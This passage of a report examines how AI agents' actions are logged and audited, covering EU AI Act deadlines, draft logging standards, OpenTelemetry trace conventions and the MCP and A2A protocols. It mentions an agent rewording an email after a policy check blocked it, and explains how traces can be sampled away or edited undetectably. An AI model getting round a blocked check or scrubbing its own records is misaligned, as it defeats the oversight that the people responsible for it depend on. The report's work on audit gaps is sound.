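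The Act exempts some systems that perform only minor tasks within a listed use, such as sorting applications into folders. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a group of agents as one system if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, and a part loses its exemption if the whole influences key aspects of the decision. A firm therefore could not avoid the logging duties by dividing recruitment among five small agents. The guidelines were out for consultation in May 2026, so this wording may change.

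The larger gap arises because the Act classifies systems mainly by purpose, while an agent's capacity for harm depends heavily on its tools and permissions. A coding agent that deletes a customer's database, or an office agent that emails trade secrets to a competitor, may not have a purpose on the Act's list.

### Why the duties start in 2027 and 2028

None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. The main high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Machinery will follow separate rules, which the Commission must add to machinery law by 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original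 start date.

The Omnibus cites late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. The pace of a technical committee in which industry experts play a large part therefore helped determine when the law would take effect.

Some agents will have even longer to comply. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market at the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and one lawful sale of a given type and model before then exempts later copies too. An agent for screening applicants that was first sold in November 2027 could remain exempt from the logging duties for as long as its design stayed the same. Vendors often replace the model inside an agent, which might count as a significant change, but the recital that explains the rule does not settle this. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply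 by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" under "other emerging AI technologies" in its codes for organisations that want to assess high-risk systems. The code helps authorities record which assessors are competent to examine agents, but does not add any logging requirements for agents.

### ISO/IEC 24970 and its information model

ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard on AI logging. National standards bodies voted on its draft from November 2025 to February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had become a final draft by June 2026. It is unconfirmed whether ISO has since published it. DIN, the German standards institute, uses the number "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" on its page *Artificial intelligence* (2026) but still lists the work as a project.

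ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that went to the ballot, covers AI systems of every kind. To judge how much it demands, a reader has to watch the verbs. In ISO documents "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. The draft's description of a log entry uses "can". An entry can include a timestamp, an identifier for the source, a code for the type of event, the data itself (the payload) and a level of severity. For the office agent's email, an entry along these lines might read:

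```
timestamp:   2026-11-30T10:02:41Z
source:      office-agent-4
event code:  user request outcome
payload:     message accepted, attachment 91ae
severity:    information
```

The five components include no separate place for the person who authorised the action or for the chain of delegation, both of which Kühlewind and Birkholz include in their sample record. A company could put this information in the payload under names it chooses.

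The draft's firmest requirements concern risk. An organisation "shall" consider risk when it decides which events to detect, which are relevant and which to log. Its technical documentation must then explain and justify the criteria. For example, if the provider of a recruitment agent identified unfair rejection as the main risk, it would have good grounds to log every ranking and every human override, and might treat the agent's calendar searches as irrelevant. An auditor could read the justification and challenge that choice, which would be harder if nobody had explained the gaps in the log.

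The method works less well for actions that nobody foresaw. If the recruitment agent found a way to email applicants directly, and the provider had never considered this a risk, the log might not record the emails. According to the draft's introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running", and what is relevant can change as a system interacts with other AI systems. Many agents normally interact with other AI systems.

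An annex to the draft standard contains an information model, which describes the data in a log and how the pieces relate. The annex is informative, so a company can follow the standard without adopting the model. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association, describes the model as a sample structure that companies can adapt, and notes that the draft imposes no fixed schema. This flexibility suits a standard that has to cover hospital scanners as well as chatbots, but it also means that two companies could both comply and still produce logs that the same program can't read.

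VDE's summary of the required contents is more encouraging for anyone investigating an agent, because it includes failed operations, retries, fallback steps and escalation to a person. Nian and colleagues describe a case where an agent altered an email after a policy check had blocked it. A log with those details could expose the workaround, but that would depend on whether the company treated the block as a failure. To an engineer, a check that stops a message has worked correctly.

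Outsiders may see the logs only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store them securely and later delete them. This protects the people whose data are in the logs, but someone the agent harmed must rely on an authority or a court to obtain the evidence.

### How prEN 18229-1 builds on it

CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the European counterpart, a draft with the number prEN 18229-1. The joint AI committee of the two European bodies sent it out for enquiry in May 2026, the stage at which national members comment and vote. The Commission had asked for the work. Where ISO/IEC 24970 describes logging in general, the European draft follows the structure of Article 12:

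| Subject in Article 12 | Where prEN 18229-1 covers it |
|---|---|
| Situations in which the system may present a risk | Clauses 5.5.2 and 5.5.3 |
| Substantial modification of the system | Clause 5.5.4 |
| The provider's monitoring after sale | Clause 5.5.5 |
| The deployer's monitoring in use | Clause 5.5.6 |
| Remote biometric identification | Clause 5.6 |

Other clauses cover privacy and the storage, retention and protection of logs. One covers continually reassessing which events to log, which could help with agents that gain new tools or start to behave differently after release. According to VDE, the draft also distinguishes changes inside the system, such as in its performance, from changes in its users or surroundings.

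Smith attributes the division of labour to the Vienna Agreement, which ISO and CEN have used since 1991 to avoid writing the same standard twice. ISO takes the lead where technical experts already agree on the problem, and CEN works alongside or builds on the result. The European standard prEN 18229-1 makes parts of ISO/IEC 24970 compulsory for anyone who claims to follow it, along with parts of the European standards on risk management and quality management. A provider may therefore need four documents, which it generally has to buy, and a delay to one could delay the others. The catalogue lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970, less than six months before the duties begin for listed uses.

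### Why citation matters

ISO and CEN are private associations, so publishing a standard does not give it legal effect. When CEN and CENELEC finish a standard that the Commission requested, the Commission assesses whether it meets the request and the law. The Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal only if it does, and this citation creates the presumption of compliance.

If a provider followed the standard and an authority still found fault with its logging, the authority would then have to rebut the presumption. The presumption would extend only to the parts of the AI Act that the standard is meant to cover, which are listed in Annex ZA of prEN 18229-1. A provider could still follow ISO/IEC 24970 on its own and offer this as evidence, but an authority would be free to disagree.

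The presumption of conformity depends on a standard's citation, though people in the industry sometimes treat publication as the decisive step. *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (Lagonsin, 2026) covered the July 2026 publication by BSI, the British standards institution, of its edition of EN 18286, the companion standard on quality management. It described the standard as a route to show compliance, and the standard can serve as one. Codes of practice have even less effect, and the Omnibus states that they do not grant a presumption of conformity.

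### Logging a task that crosses several agents

Both standards organise logging around events in an AI system, which fits a scanner or a credit-scoring program well. Agents are harder to cover because one task can pass through many systems. For example, the manufacturer's recruitment agent might rank the applicants before another company's agent checks their references and a third company's agent sends the rejections. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the three agents might count as a single high-risk system, but each company would still hold its own agent's logs.

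The ISO draft addresses part of this. It covers logs from interacting AI systems, including when one hands a decision to another. It also requires traceability between events, but only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. A provider could argue that following a task into another company's software is not technically feasible.

An applicant who challenged the rejection would need to know whether the reference check had changed the ranking. The draft recommends that timestamps use a common format and that entries follow the order of events where possible, which would help an auditor line up the three logs. If the agents handled hundreds of applicants at once, the auditor could not tell from the times alone which check belonged to which applicant. The auditor would need a shared identifier like the one Kühlewind and Birkholz propose,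 but the draft's list of log entry components does not include one.

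## OpenTelemetry's conventions for agent traces, 2024 to 2026

Engineers who run large websites have used shared identifiers of this kind for more than fifteen years. OpenTelemetry, which grew out of their work, began defining standard names for the actions of AI models and agents in 2024. Coding agents such as VS Code Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code can now export telemetry through it, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*. The names were still officially in development in August 2026. By default, a trace does not show whom an agent emailed.

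### How a trace identifier travels

A single web search can pass through hundreds of machines, each with its own log. When the search is slow, an engineer has to find the machine that caused the delay. Google built an internal system called Dapper to help with this and described it publicly in 2010. Dapper gave each request an identifier, which every machine passed on to the next. Twitter and Uber later released similar tools. The technique is called distributed tracing. A span records one operation with its start, end and attributes, and a trace links the spans of one task.

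At first, each tracing tool needed its own code inside every program it traced. OpenTracing and Google's OpenCensus, both open-source projects, each offered a common alternative, so programmers had to choose between them. The two projects merged in 2019 to form OpenTelemetry, which belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

The W3C standardised the way the identifier travels. Its Trace Context recommendation of February 2020 defines a line that a program adds to its web requests. When the office agent's software asks the mail gateway to send the contract, the line might read:

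```
traceparent: 00-7c1e0b5a94d2486fa3b8e6d10f27c954-a1f04c7be2935d68-01
```

The four parts are the format version, the trace identifier, the identifier of the caller's span, and a set of flags. The final 1 means the caller may have recorded its own span. The gateway keeps the trace identifier, creates an identifier for its own span, and records the caller's span as the parent. If the gateway then calls a virus scanner to check the attachment, it sends the same trace identifier, with the gateway's span as the new parent. An engineer can later collect every span with that trace identifier and rebuild the tree from the parent links.

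The trace breaks wherever a service doesn't pass the line on. Email between companies has no standard field for it, so this trace would end at the manufacturer's gateway. The W3C also allows a service at the edge of a company's network to discard an incoming identifier and start a new trace, as protection against hostile traffic. The three companies in the recruitment example could use Trace Context to match up their logs only if each accepted the identifier from the one before.

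### The email as a trace

An identifier only links spans, while OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions give their contents a common vocabulary of agreed attribute names and meanings. The older conventions cover areas such as web requests and database queries. In April 2024 the project formed a group for generative AI, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide from Greptime, which sells a telemetry database. The group began with model calls and later added agents and tools.

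Under these conventions, the email that sent the contract would produce a trace like this:

```
invoke_agent office-agent-4      10:02:11 to 10:02:44
├── chat gpt-4o                  10:02:12 to 10:02:15   requests a file search
├── execute_tool search_files    10:02:15 to 10:02:17
├── chat gpt-4o                  10:02:18 to 10:02:21   requests the email
├── execute_tool send_message    10:02:39 to 10:02:41
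└── chat gpt-4o                  10:02:42 to 10:02:44   reports to the employee
```

The top span covers the whole task, the "chat" spans cover calls to the model, and the "execute_tool" spans cover the work of the tools. Three of the six spans might contain the following, with real attribute names and invented values:

```
invoke_agent office-agent-4
  span identifier                  5be20d7719c4a836
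  gen_ai.operation.name            invoke_agent
  gen_ai.provider.name             openai
  gen_ai.agent.name                office-agent-4
  gen_ai.agent.version             2.3.0
  gen_ai.conversation.id           conv_31

chat gpt-4o  (second call)
  parent                           5be20d7719c4a836
  gen_ai.request.model             gpt-4o
  gen_ai.response.model            gpt-4o-2024-08-06
  gen_ai.provider.name             openai
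  gen_ai.operation.name            chat
  gen_ai.response.finish_reasons   ["tool_calls"]
  gen_ai.usage.input_tokens        2841
  gen_ai.usage.output_tokens       64

execute_tool send_message
  span identifier                  a1f04c7be2935d68
  parent                           5be20d7719c4a836
  gen_ai.operation.name            execute_tool
  gen_ai.tool.name                 send_message
  gen_ai.tool.call.id              call_83
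  gen_ai.tool.call.arguments       {"to": "lawyer@firm.example",
                                    "attachment": "contract.pdf"}
  gen_ai.tool.call.result          {"status": "accepted"}
```

This record is useful for understanding how the agent works. It shows that the software specified "gpt-4o" and that a particular dated version produced the response, which matters if the supplier later replaces the model behind the name. It also shows that the second call ended because the model issued a tool request.

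The trace does not record the employee's consent. The software waited for a click between 10:02:21 and 10:02:39, but the trace shows only an 18-second gap. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* attribute list has no entry for an approval, the person who made the request, or the authority behind it. OpenTelemetry has a general attribute elsewhere for a user's identifier, and a company could add its own span for the click, but an auditor could not expect two companies to record the click the same way.

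### Required, recommended and opt-in attributes

OpenTelemetry gives every attribute a requirement level. Software must record a "conditionally required" attribute in stated circumstances, such as when the information is available, and should record an "opt-in" attribute only if someone has turned it on. The table shows the main attributes at each level in version 1.40, as set out in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

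| Level | Agent span | Model-call span | Tool span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Operation, provider | Operation, provider | Operation |
| Conditionally required | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation; error type | Requested model; conversation; error type | Error type |
| Recommended | Answering model, token counts | Answering model, token counts, reason for stopping | Tool's name and type, identifier of the call |
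| Opt-in | Messages, system instructions | Messages, system instructions, tool definitions | Arguments, result |

The tool span, which matters most to an investigator, has the fewest requirements. In version 1.40, the span for a successful tool call could meet them by recording only the operation "execute_tool", without identifying the tool. Version 1.41 required the span's name to include the tool's name.

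The recipient's address appears in the tool's arguments and the model's output, both of which are opt-in. With the default settings, the manufacturer would know from the trace that a tool called "send_message" ran for two seconds without an error, but could not use it to settle the dispute over the address. This is a practical case of the result that Nian and colleagues proved about missing fields.

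OpenTelemetry leaves prompts and outputs out of traces by default because they are often large and may exceed the limits of the systems that store telemetry. They can contain personal data that the law restricts. Companies may also want different people to have access to operational data and to users' messages, but anyone who can open a trace can read the content stored in it. An earlier edition of the conventions, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed software to capture prompts as long as users could turn this off. Under the current rule, users have to turn capture on.

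A company that does want the content can put it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to uses such as testing before release. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, with separate access controls, and putting only a reference on the span. Separate storage would suit an auditor well, since the company could keep the messages for years and delete the rest of the trace after a month. But it is optional, and in spring 2026 the project had not yet agreed on how to write the reference.

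### Changes from version 1.36 to version 1.41

The first editions were thin. Versions 1.27 and 1.28, from 2024, had nothing for tools or agents, as Groves recalled in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (2026), a conference talk by an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog. Groves dates "a real spec to believe in" to version 1.37, in mid-2025. Later versions then added to it quickly:

| Version | Main changes |
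|---|---|
| 1.37 | Attributes that hold the whole conversation replace a separate event for each message; "gen_ai.provider.name" replaces "gen_ai.system" |
| 1.38 | An event for the results of quality evaluations; more detail on tool calls |
| 1.39 | Names for calls made through MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools |
| 1.40 | Spans for document retrieval; an attribute for the agent's version |
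| 1.41 | Separate spans for remote agents and for agents inside the same program; a span for fixed workflows |

According to Greptime, the change in version 1.37 was made because long conversations had produced large numbers of small events that engineers found hard to search and connect. After the split in version 1.41, an agent running inside the same program no longer has attributes for a server address or token usage on its own span, according to the project's release notes, copied in GitHub's *feat(semconv): update dependency open-telemetry/semantic-conventions to v1.41.1* (2026).

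The project made version 1.36 a baseline to avoid breaking existing dashboards. Software that already produced that version or an older one should continue to do so unless the user sets the OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN option. Groves observed that this almost creates two sets of conventions. In May 2026, even OpenTelemetry's own Python library, which Groves ranked among the best, still produced names derived from version 1.28 by default.

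Two companies could therefore install the same library and produce different records. An auditor who searched for "gen_ai.provider.name" might find nothing in one company's records and wrongly conclude that its agent had made no model calls. Groves similarly warns engineers that a dashboard querying the wrong name displays zeros without reporting an error.

### The move to a separate repository and the false reports of stability

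In June 2026, version 1.42.0 moved all the generative AI conventions out of the main collection and into their own repository (Datadog, *OpenTelemetry News*, 2026). The new repository dates from 5 May and had 123 open issues by 22 May (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, explains that the move let the conventions change and be versioned independently of the rest. The main site now marks the old definitions as moved, but the project has not abandoned them.

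In spring 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* listed the official status as "Development" and referred to a future time "before the GenAI conventions are marked as stable". Wang checked the new repository on 21 August 2026 and found the same status and no official release. In late November the main site still pointed readers to that repository.

Several websites nevertheless reported that the conventions were stable, and they disagreed about when this had happened:

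- AmtocSoft's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) dated it to version 1.27 in late 2025. In fact, version 1.27 came out in 2024, and its documentation, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for Generative AI systems*, had the status "Experimental" and recommended "limited non-critical workloads".
- CallSphere's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions for AI Agents in 2026* (2026) stated that the spans for model calls had left experimental status in early 2026. OpenTelemetry's own page on those spans still marked them "Development" that spring.
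- Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, reported a stable release in June 2026, apparently mistaking the move for one. Shah's sample code uses "gen_ai.system" and "gen_ai.prompt", both of which the project had already deprecated.

OpenTelemetry promises not to make breaking changes to stable conventions, but it can rename a "Development" attribute in the next version. A contract that requires "OpenTelemetry-compliant agent logs" without naming a version therefore does not fix the format. *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*, a guide by the consultancy Rubinlake, advises companies to choose one version and budget for later renaming. Greptime, however, considers the main concepts settled enough to build on.

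### OpenInference and OpenLLMetry

OpenTelemetry's group started after several companies had already invented their own attribute names. Two of the best-known alternatives are OpenInference, from Arize, and OpenLLMetry, from Traceloop. Both use OpenTelemetry's underlying trace format, so the same systems can receive and store their spans, but the attributes differ. For example, the number of input tokens is "gen_ai.usage.input_tokens" in OpenTelemetry's conventions and "llm.token_count.prompt" in OpenInference, so a program that adds up only one of these attributes will miss tokens recorded under the other.

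OpenLLMetry has mostly adopted the common names. According to Groves, it began replacing its own "llm" prefix with "gen_ai" in early 2026, and by May had finished the parts that cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Gemini. It still sent the old names too, to avoid breaking its users' systems. Groves also found that it had adopted the new names for messages but not the structure that should go with them. A later code change on GitHub gives its Anthropic component structured attributes based on version 1.40.

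OpenInference had converged much less by May 2026. It produced its own names by default, and its adapters for software that already followed version 1.37 replaced the "gen_ai" attributes with "llm" ones. If the manufacturer bought an agent that followed OpenTelemetry's conventions and connected it through such an adapter, the standard names would be lost before the trace reached storage. Only a system that supports OpenInference could then use the trace.

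These findings come from a ranking that Groves jokingly called "totally objective", and Datadog sells a service that competes with Arize's. But the attribute names are public, so anyone can check this part of the ranking.

Both projects may become less important, because they exist partly to add tracing to software that lacks it. Newer toolkits for building agents, including Microsoft Agent Framework, AWS Strands and Pydantic AI, now produce traces that use OpenTelemetry's names. Version 1.38 of the conventions in turn adopted Pydantic AI's extensions for evaluation results.

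Shared names still don't guarantee usable records. Groves found that Spring AI, a toolkit for Java programmers, used the right names but sent every value as text, so a receiving system had to convert "42" into a number before it could add up token counts. Companies' own code varied even more. Groves recommended ignoring claims of compatibility, looking at the raw output, and checking it against the conventions with Weaver, an OpenTelemetry tool.

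### Why a trace is weak evidence

Companies often keep only a sample of their traces because storing all of them is expensive. The first version of Google's Dapper kept about one in 1,024. OpenTelemetry keeps every trace by default, but a company with heavy traffic is likely to change that. If the manufacturer keeps one trace in ten at random, there is only a 10% chance that it kept the trace of a particular disputed email. If the agent sent 20 suspicious emails in separate tasks, there is a 12% chance (0.9^20) that it kept none of their traces.

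Choosing carefully which traces to keep is harder with agents than with ordinary software. A company might want to keep every trace in which an agent sends email outside the company, but nobody knows which tools the agent will use when a task begins. The company would have to hold each trace until the task ended and then decide, which is possible but takes more memory and infrastructure.

Sampling also weakens the comparison between different services' records. The flags at the end of the "traceparent" line indicate whether the caller kept its span, and by default OpenTelemetry's software follows the caller's choice. If the agent's software sent 00 instead of 01, a mail gateway and a virus scanner with default settings would also leave out their spans. The party under investigation could therefore remove the whole trace with one decision, and an auditor would have to rely on the gateway's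 ordinary mail log.

Other spans go missing by accident. Software generally sends a span only after the operation ends, so if an operation crashes the program, its span may never be sent. OpenTelemetry's standard component for sending spans in batches discards new ones when its queue is full (2,048 spans by default). Groves describes how spans can also appear twice when a toolkit and an added wrapper both record the same step, which could make one email look like two.

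A trace also covers only the steps that someone has instrumented to produce spans. Wang points out that a gateway for model traffic cannot record planning or tool use that never passes through it. If the office agent uses a tool to run a script that sends ten emails, the trace might contain only a single "execute_tool" span.

Even a trace that reaches storage may have changed on the way. Many companies send telemetry through the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that can filter, rename, shorten or delete data before passing it on. Removing the recipient from every trace takes one line in its settings:

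```
delete_key(span.attributes, "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments")
```

A company might add that line to protect its customers' privacy or to hide a mistake, and the stored trace would look the same either way. A similar line could replace one address with another. Companies can also attach their own code, called a hook, where the software captures messages. OpenTelemetry states that the hook should be able to "enrich and modify" the span and the messages before the software records them.

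A later reader could not detect such an edit from the trace alone. The conventions have no attribute for a signature or for the fingerprint of an earlier span. The trace identifier is a random number, so it stays the same when the contents change. In the ranking by Nian and colleagues, a trace in an ordinary database would have the lowest level of protection.

### Signed records that refer to traces

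Much of this criticism holds OpenTelemetry to a requirement its designers were not trying to meet. Engineers need traces that are cheap, quick to search and safe to share among colleagues. Sampling keeps the cost down, and editing lets a company remove a password or a patient's name that should never have been recorded. A format that forbade sampling or editing would probably have far fewer users.

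Traces can also reveal problems that isolated logs miss. AmtocSoft gives a good example, despite its error about the conventions' status. An agent stalled, restarted from a saved state and charged a customer $1,840 a second time. The company's logs contained both charges but nothing that connected the second to the original conversation. After the company switched to OpenTelemetry spans, it could find the retry in three clicks. This is one company's account, but the mechanism is plausible because spans can include the parent links and conversation identifiers that the earlier logs lacked.

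The agent's software could therefore write a signed record, separate from the trace, for each action with outside consequences, such as an email or a payment, and include the trace identifier in it. The sample record by Kühlewind and Birkholz already has a field for that identifier. In the contract example, the signed record would hold the recipient, the approval and a fingerprint of the attachment, while the trace would hold the file search and the model calls that came before. If someone later altered the address in the trace, it would no longer match the signed record.

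The hook that can alter messages is also a suitable place to create such records. OpenTelemetry recommends that software call the hook whether or not the sampler keeps the span, so a company could keep one trace in ten and still sign a record of every model output that requests an email. The company would need another record for the gateway's reply.

The link between the two records lasts only as long as the trace does. If the manufacturer deletes traces after 30 days and the dispute begins after 90, the identifier in the signed record refers to a trace that no longer exists. Any fact an investigator is likely to need therefore has to be in the signed record itself, and the agent's own software would still determine what that record contains.

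## Tool protocols and the foundation that holds them, 2024 to 2026

An agent's software can record everything it handles, but the services it calls can record only what it sends them. Much of what it sends depends on the tool protocol, a shared message format that agents use to call tools or other agents. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and handed to a new foundation in December 2025. An MCP message identifies the tool and its inputs but has no field for the person who made the request. Two Anthropic employees have the final say over whether to add one.

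### The contract email as an MCP message

Without a shared format, a company with ten AI applications and twenty services might have to write 200 separate connections. With MCP, it needs one client in each application and one server for each service, or thirty pieces of software in total. By December 2025, developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted the protocol, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025).

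Suppose the manufacturer puts an MCP server in front of its mail gateway. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) set out the message format in the version of July 2026. To send the contract, the agent's software would make a request like this one, which leaves out some headers and shortens the names of three metadata fields:

```
POST /mcp
Authorization: Bearer (access token)
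Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: send_message

{ "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_message",
    "arguments": { "to": "lawyer@firm.example",
                   "attachment": "contract.pdf" },
    "_meta": {
      "protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} },
      "clientInfo": { "name": "office-agent-4", "version": "2.3.0" },
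      "traceparent":
        "00-7c1e0b5a94d2486fa3b8e6d10f27c954-a1f04c7be2935d68-01"
    } } }
```

The server would pass the message to the gateway and reply:

```
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [ { "type": "text", "text": "Message accepted" } ],
    "isError": false } }
```

An investigator with a copy of both messages could answer only some of the likely questions:

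| Question | What the messages contain |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | The tool's name and all its inputs |
| Which program sent the request? | An optional name and version, supplied by the program itself |
| Which person asked for it? | No field |
| Under what authority? | No field in the message body; an access token may travel in a header |
| Did a person approve it? | No field, unless the server itself asked for approval |
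| When did it happen? | No field |
| What was the result? | The server's own text and an error flag |

This request includes the recipient's address because the tool can't work without it. In the dispute over the address, a stored copy of the request would be more useful than an OpenTelemetry trace, which omits the address by default.

The program's name is much weaker evidence because MCP does not verify it. Any program with a valid token could call itself "office-agent-4", and the specification warns against relying on the name for security decisions.

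The token is a better guide to authority, but how good a guide it is depends on the company. If the permission server issued it for one employee and one agent, the mail server can look up both and log them. A server on the employee's machine may instead take its credentials from the machine's settings. If those settings hold a key shared by the whole office, the server can't identify which employee the agent was working for.

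The error flag also has a limit. MCP returns a failed tool call to the model so that the model can correct its inputs and try again. This is sensible when a date is in the wrong format, but when a policy check has blocked the email, it encourages the altered retry that Nian and colleagues describe. The second request would have a new number, and nothing in it would mark it as a retry.

### When the server asks for approval

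MCP recommends that people always be able to refuse a tool call and that the client show them the inputs before sending the call. When the employee in the contract example clicks "yes" in the agent's own chat window, the message to the mail server contains no record of the click.

The server can also ask for approval itself by answering the first request with "input_required" and a question, such as "Send contract.pdf to lawyer@firm.example?" The client shows the employee the question and resends the call with the answer attached. The mail server's operator would then have a record of the question and the reply "accept", whereas before only the agent's operator had one.

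This would help settle the dispute over the address, though not completely. The agent's software still displays the question and returns the answer, so the mail server cannot confirm that the employee saw the right address, or saw anything. The repeated call must also use a new request number, so to link it to the first call, the server can include text that the client must send back.

### What MCP's logging feature did

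MCP had a "logging" feature from early on that let a server send the client diagnostic messages, graded by severity, so that a programmer could see why a tool was misbehaving. It was never an audit log. In the July 2026 version, a server may send these messages only for requests in which the client asks for them.

The same version deprecated the feature, meaning it still works but new software should not adopt it. Van Gent (2026) argued in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* that ordinary logging tools and OpenTelemetry already did the job better, and that a separate channel made every client and server harder to write. The argument is sound for diagnostics, and auditors lose little from the change.

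The specification's only recommendation on logging is that clients "log tool usage for audit purposes". It gives no format, fields or retention period. Its list of security duties for servers covers checking inputs and controlling access but does not mention logs. In a dispute over what the agent did, an investigator would most want the server's log, because the client's log belongs to the side under suspicion.

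The "traceparent" field in the example holds the W3C trace identifier. If the client includes it, a trace can continue through the MCP server to the mail gateway. OpenTelemetry has matching attribute names for MCP calls. But the field is optional, and Langfuse, which sells a tracing product, notes that client and server produce separate traces unless someone passes the identifier along. The official software kit for Ruby delivers the field unchanged, and the operator has to connect it to a tracing system (Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*).

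### The end of sessions in July 2026

Earlier versions offered another way to link calls. When a client connected to a server over the web, the server issued a session identifier, and the client had to include it in every later request. Someone investigating the contract email could search the mail server's log for that identifier and find the other calls from the same connection.

The July 2026 version of the protocol removed sessions, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request must now contain everything the server needs, and the server may not assume that two requests on one connection belong to the same conversation.

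The protocol dropped sessions so that it could scale. A popular service runs on many machines, and previously either each client had to keep returning to the machine that held its session or all the machines had to share a session store. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the release candidate in May and explained that any machine could now handle any request. Google, which needed the protocol to handle millions of simultaneous queries, said it had led the change.

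A request number cannot replace the session. It only has to differ from the numbers of the sender's other unanswered requests, so "7" might appear many times in one day's log. If the connection breaks before the reply arrives, the client has to send the call again under a new number. The mail server's log might then hold two requests to send the same contract, and a reader could not tell from the numbers whether the agent meant to send two emails or the client was retrying after a network failure.

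A tool's designer can supply a link instead. The mail server could return an identifier when the agent creates a draft and require that identifier when the agent sends it. The model would have to pass it on as an ordinary input, so the identifier would appear in both requests. A tool that sends mail in one step has no such identifier.

Session identifiers never reliably showed which actions belonged to the same task. One session could mix several conversations, and the file server and the mail server each issued their own identifier, so neither identifier could connect the file search to the email. A trace identifier can connect them, but investigators lose a link that the server controlled. The client now supplies the most useful identifier and may omit it.

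The July version made it easier to monitor agents' tool calls independently. Web requests must now carry the tool's name in a header, and servers reject requests whose header and body don't match. A company could route all its agents' calls through one checkpoint that logs every tool name without reading the contents. Comparing that list with an agent's own log would reveal any calls missing from the agent's log.

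### Task and context identifiers in A2A

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation that June, covers work that one agent hands to another. Its messages make related actions easier to link than MCP's do. The receiving agent assigns each job a task identifier and reports its state, such as "working", "input-required" or "completed". A context identifier groups related tasks.

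In the recruitment example, the manufacturer's agent might ask another company's agent to check an applicant's references, then send it a follow-up question the next day. If both tasks used the same context identifier, either company could find the whole exchange in its log. But if the second company's agent passed part of the check to a third company, that agent could open a new task with new identifiers, which the manufacturer's log would not contain. A2A, like MCP, keeps credentials in web headers rather than in the message, so neither identifier shows who authorised the work.

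### Why control of the protocol matters for records

The mail server's operator can't log an approval that never reaches the server, so whoever decides which fields an MCP message contains also limits what outsiders can record. MCP does let companies add metadata under their own prefix, so the manufacturer could put the employee's identifier in a field called "com.example/approved-by" and program its own mail server to store it. But an outside service would not know what the field meant, and an auditor could not expect to find it in another company's records.

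Only MCP's maintainers, who control the specification, can make a field compulsory for everyone. They have done so for technical details such as the protocol version, and a server must reject any request that lacks it. If they also required a reference to the user's authority, calls without one would fail, much as unlogged certificates do in Chrome. Unlike Google, the maintainers would depend on the companies that write servers to enforce the rule, but the protocol's popularity gives those companies a reason to do so. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported almost half a billion monthly downloads of the protocol's main software kits by July 2026, though such counts include automated downloads.

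### The Agentic AI Foundation's members and fees

The Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation on 9 December 2025. Anthropic contributed MCP. The payments company Block contributed goose, a program for building and running agents, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for files that give coding agents instructions about a project.

The top tier of membership is closed. Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists these terms for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

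| Tier | Fee | Main rights |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limit of eight) | $350,000 | Guaranteed board seat, full voting rights, influence over budget and new projects |
| Gold | $200,000 | Can nominate a candidate for a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | Can join working groups and nominate people for committees |
| Associate (non-profits, universities, governments) | None | Can take part, but has no vote or board seat |

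The platinum members are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In February 2026 another 97 companies and organisations joined, 18 of them as gold members, bringing the total to 146 (Agentic AI Foundation (2026)). At the listed rates, the 36 gold members would together pay $7.2 million and the eight platinum members $2.8 million, but the gold members as a group have much less say. Most members sell software or services, but the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, joined as a silver member.

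The foundation's funders have seats on its technical committee. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, reports that the committee has one representative from each of the eight platinum members. It sets the requirements for new projects and reviews applications, and anyone can watch its meetings. The foundation has seven working groups, including one on "observability and traceability", which covers audits and forensics. Platinum and gold members chair the groups, which send their proposals to the board and the technical committee.

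The foundation's board controls money and strategy, but the MCP project's maintainers, who serve as individuals, control the text of the specification.

### Who can change the specification

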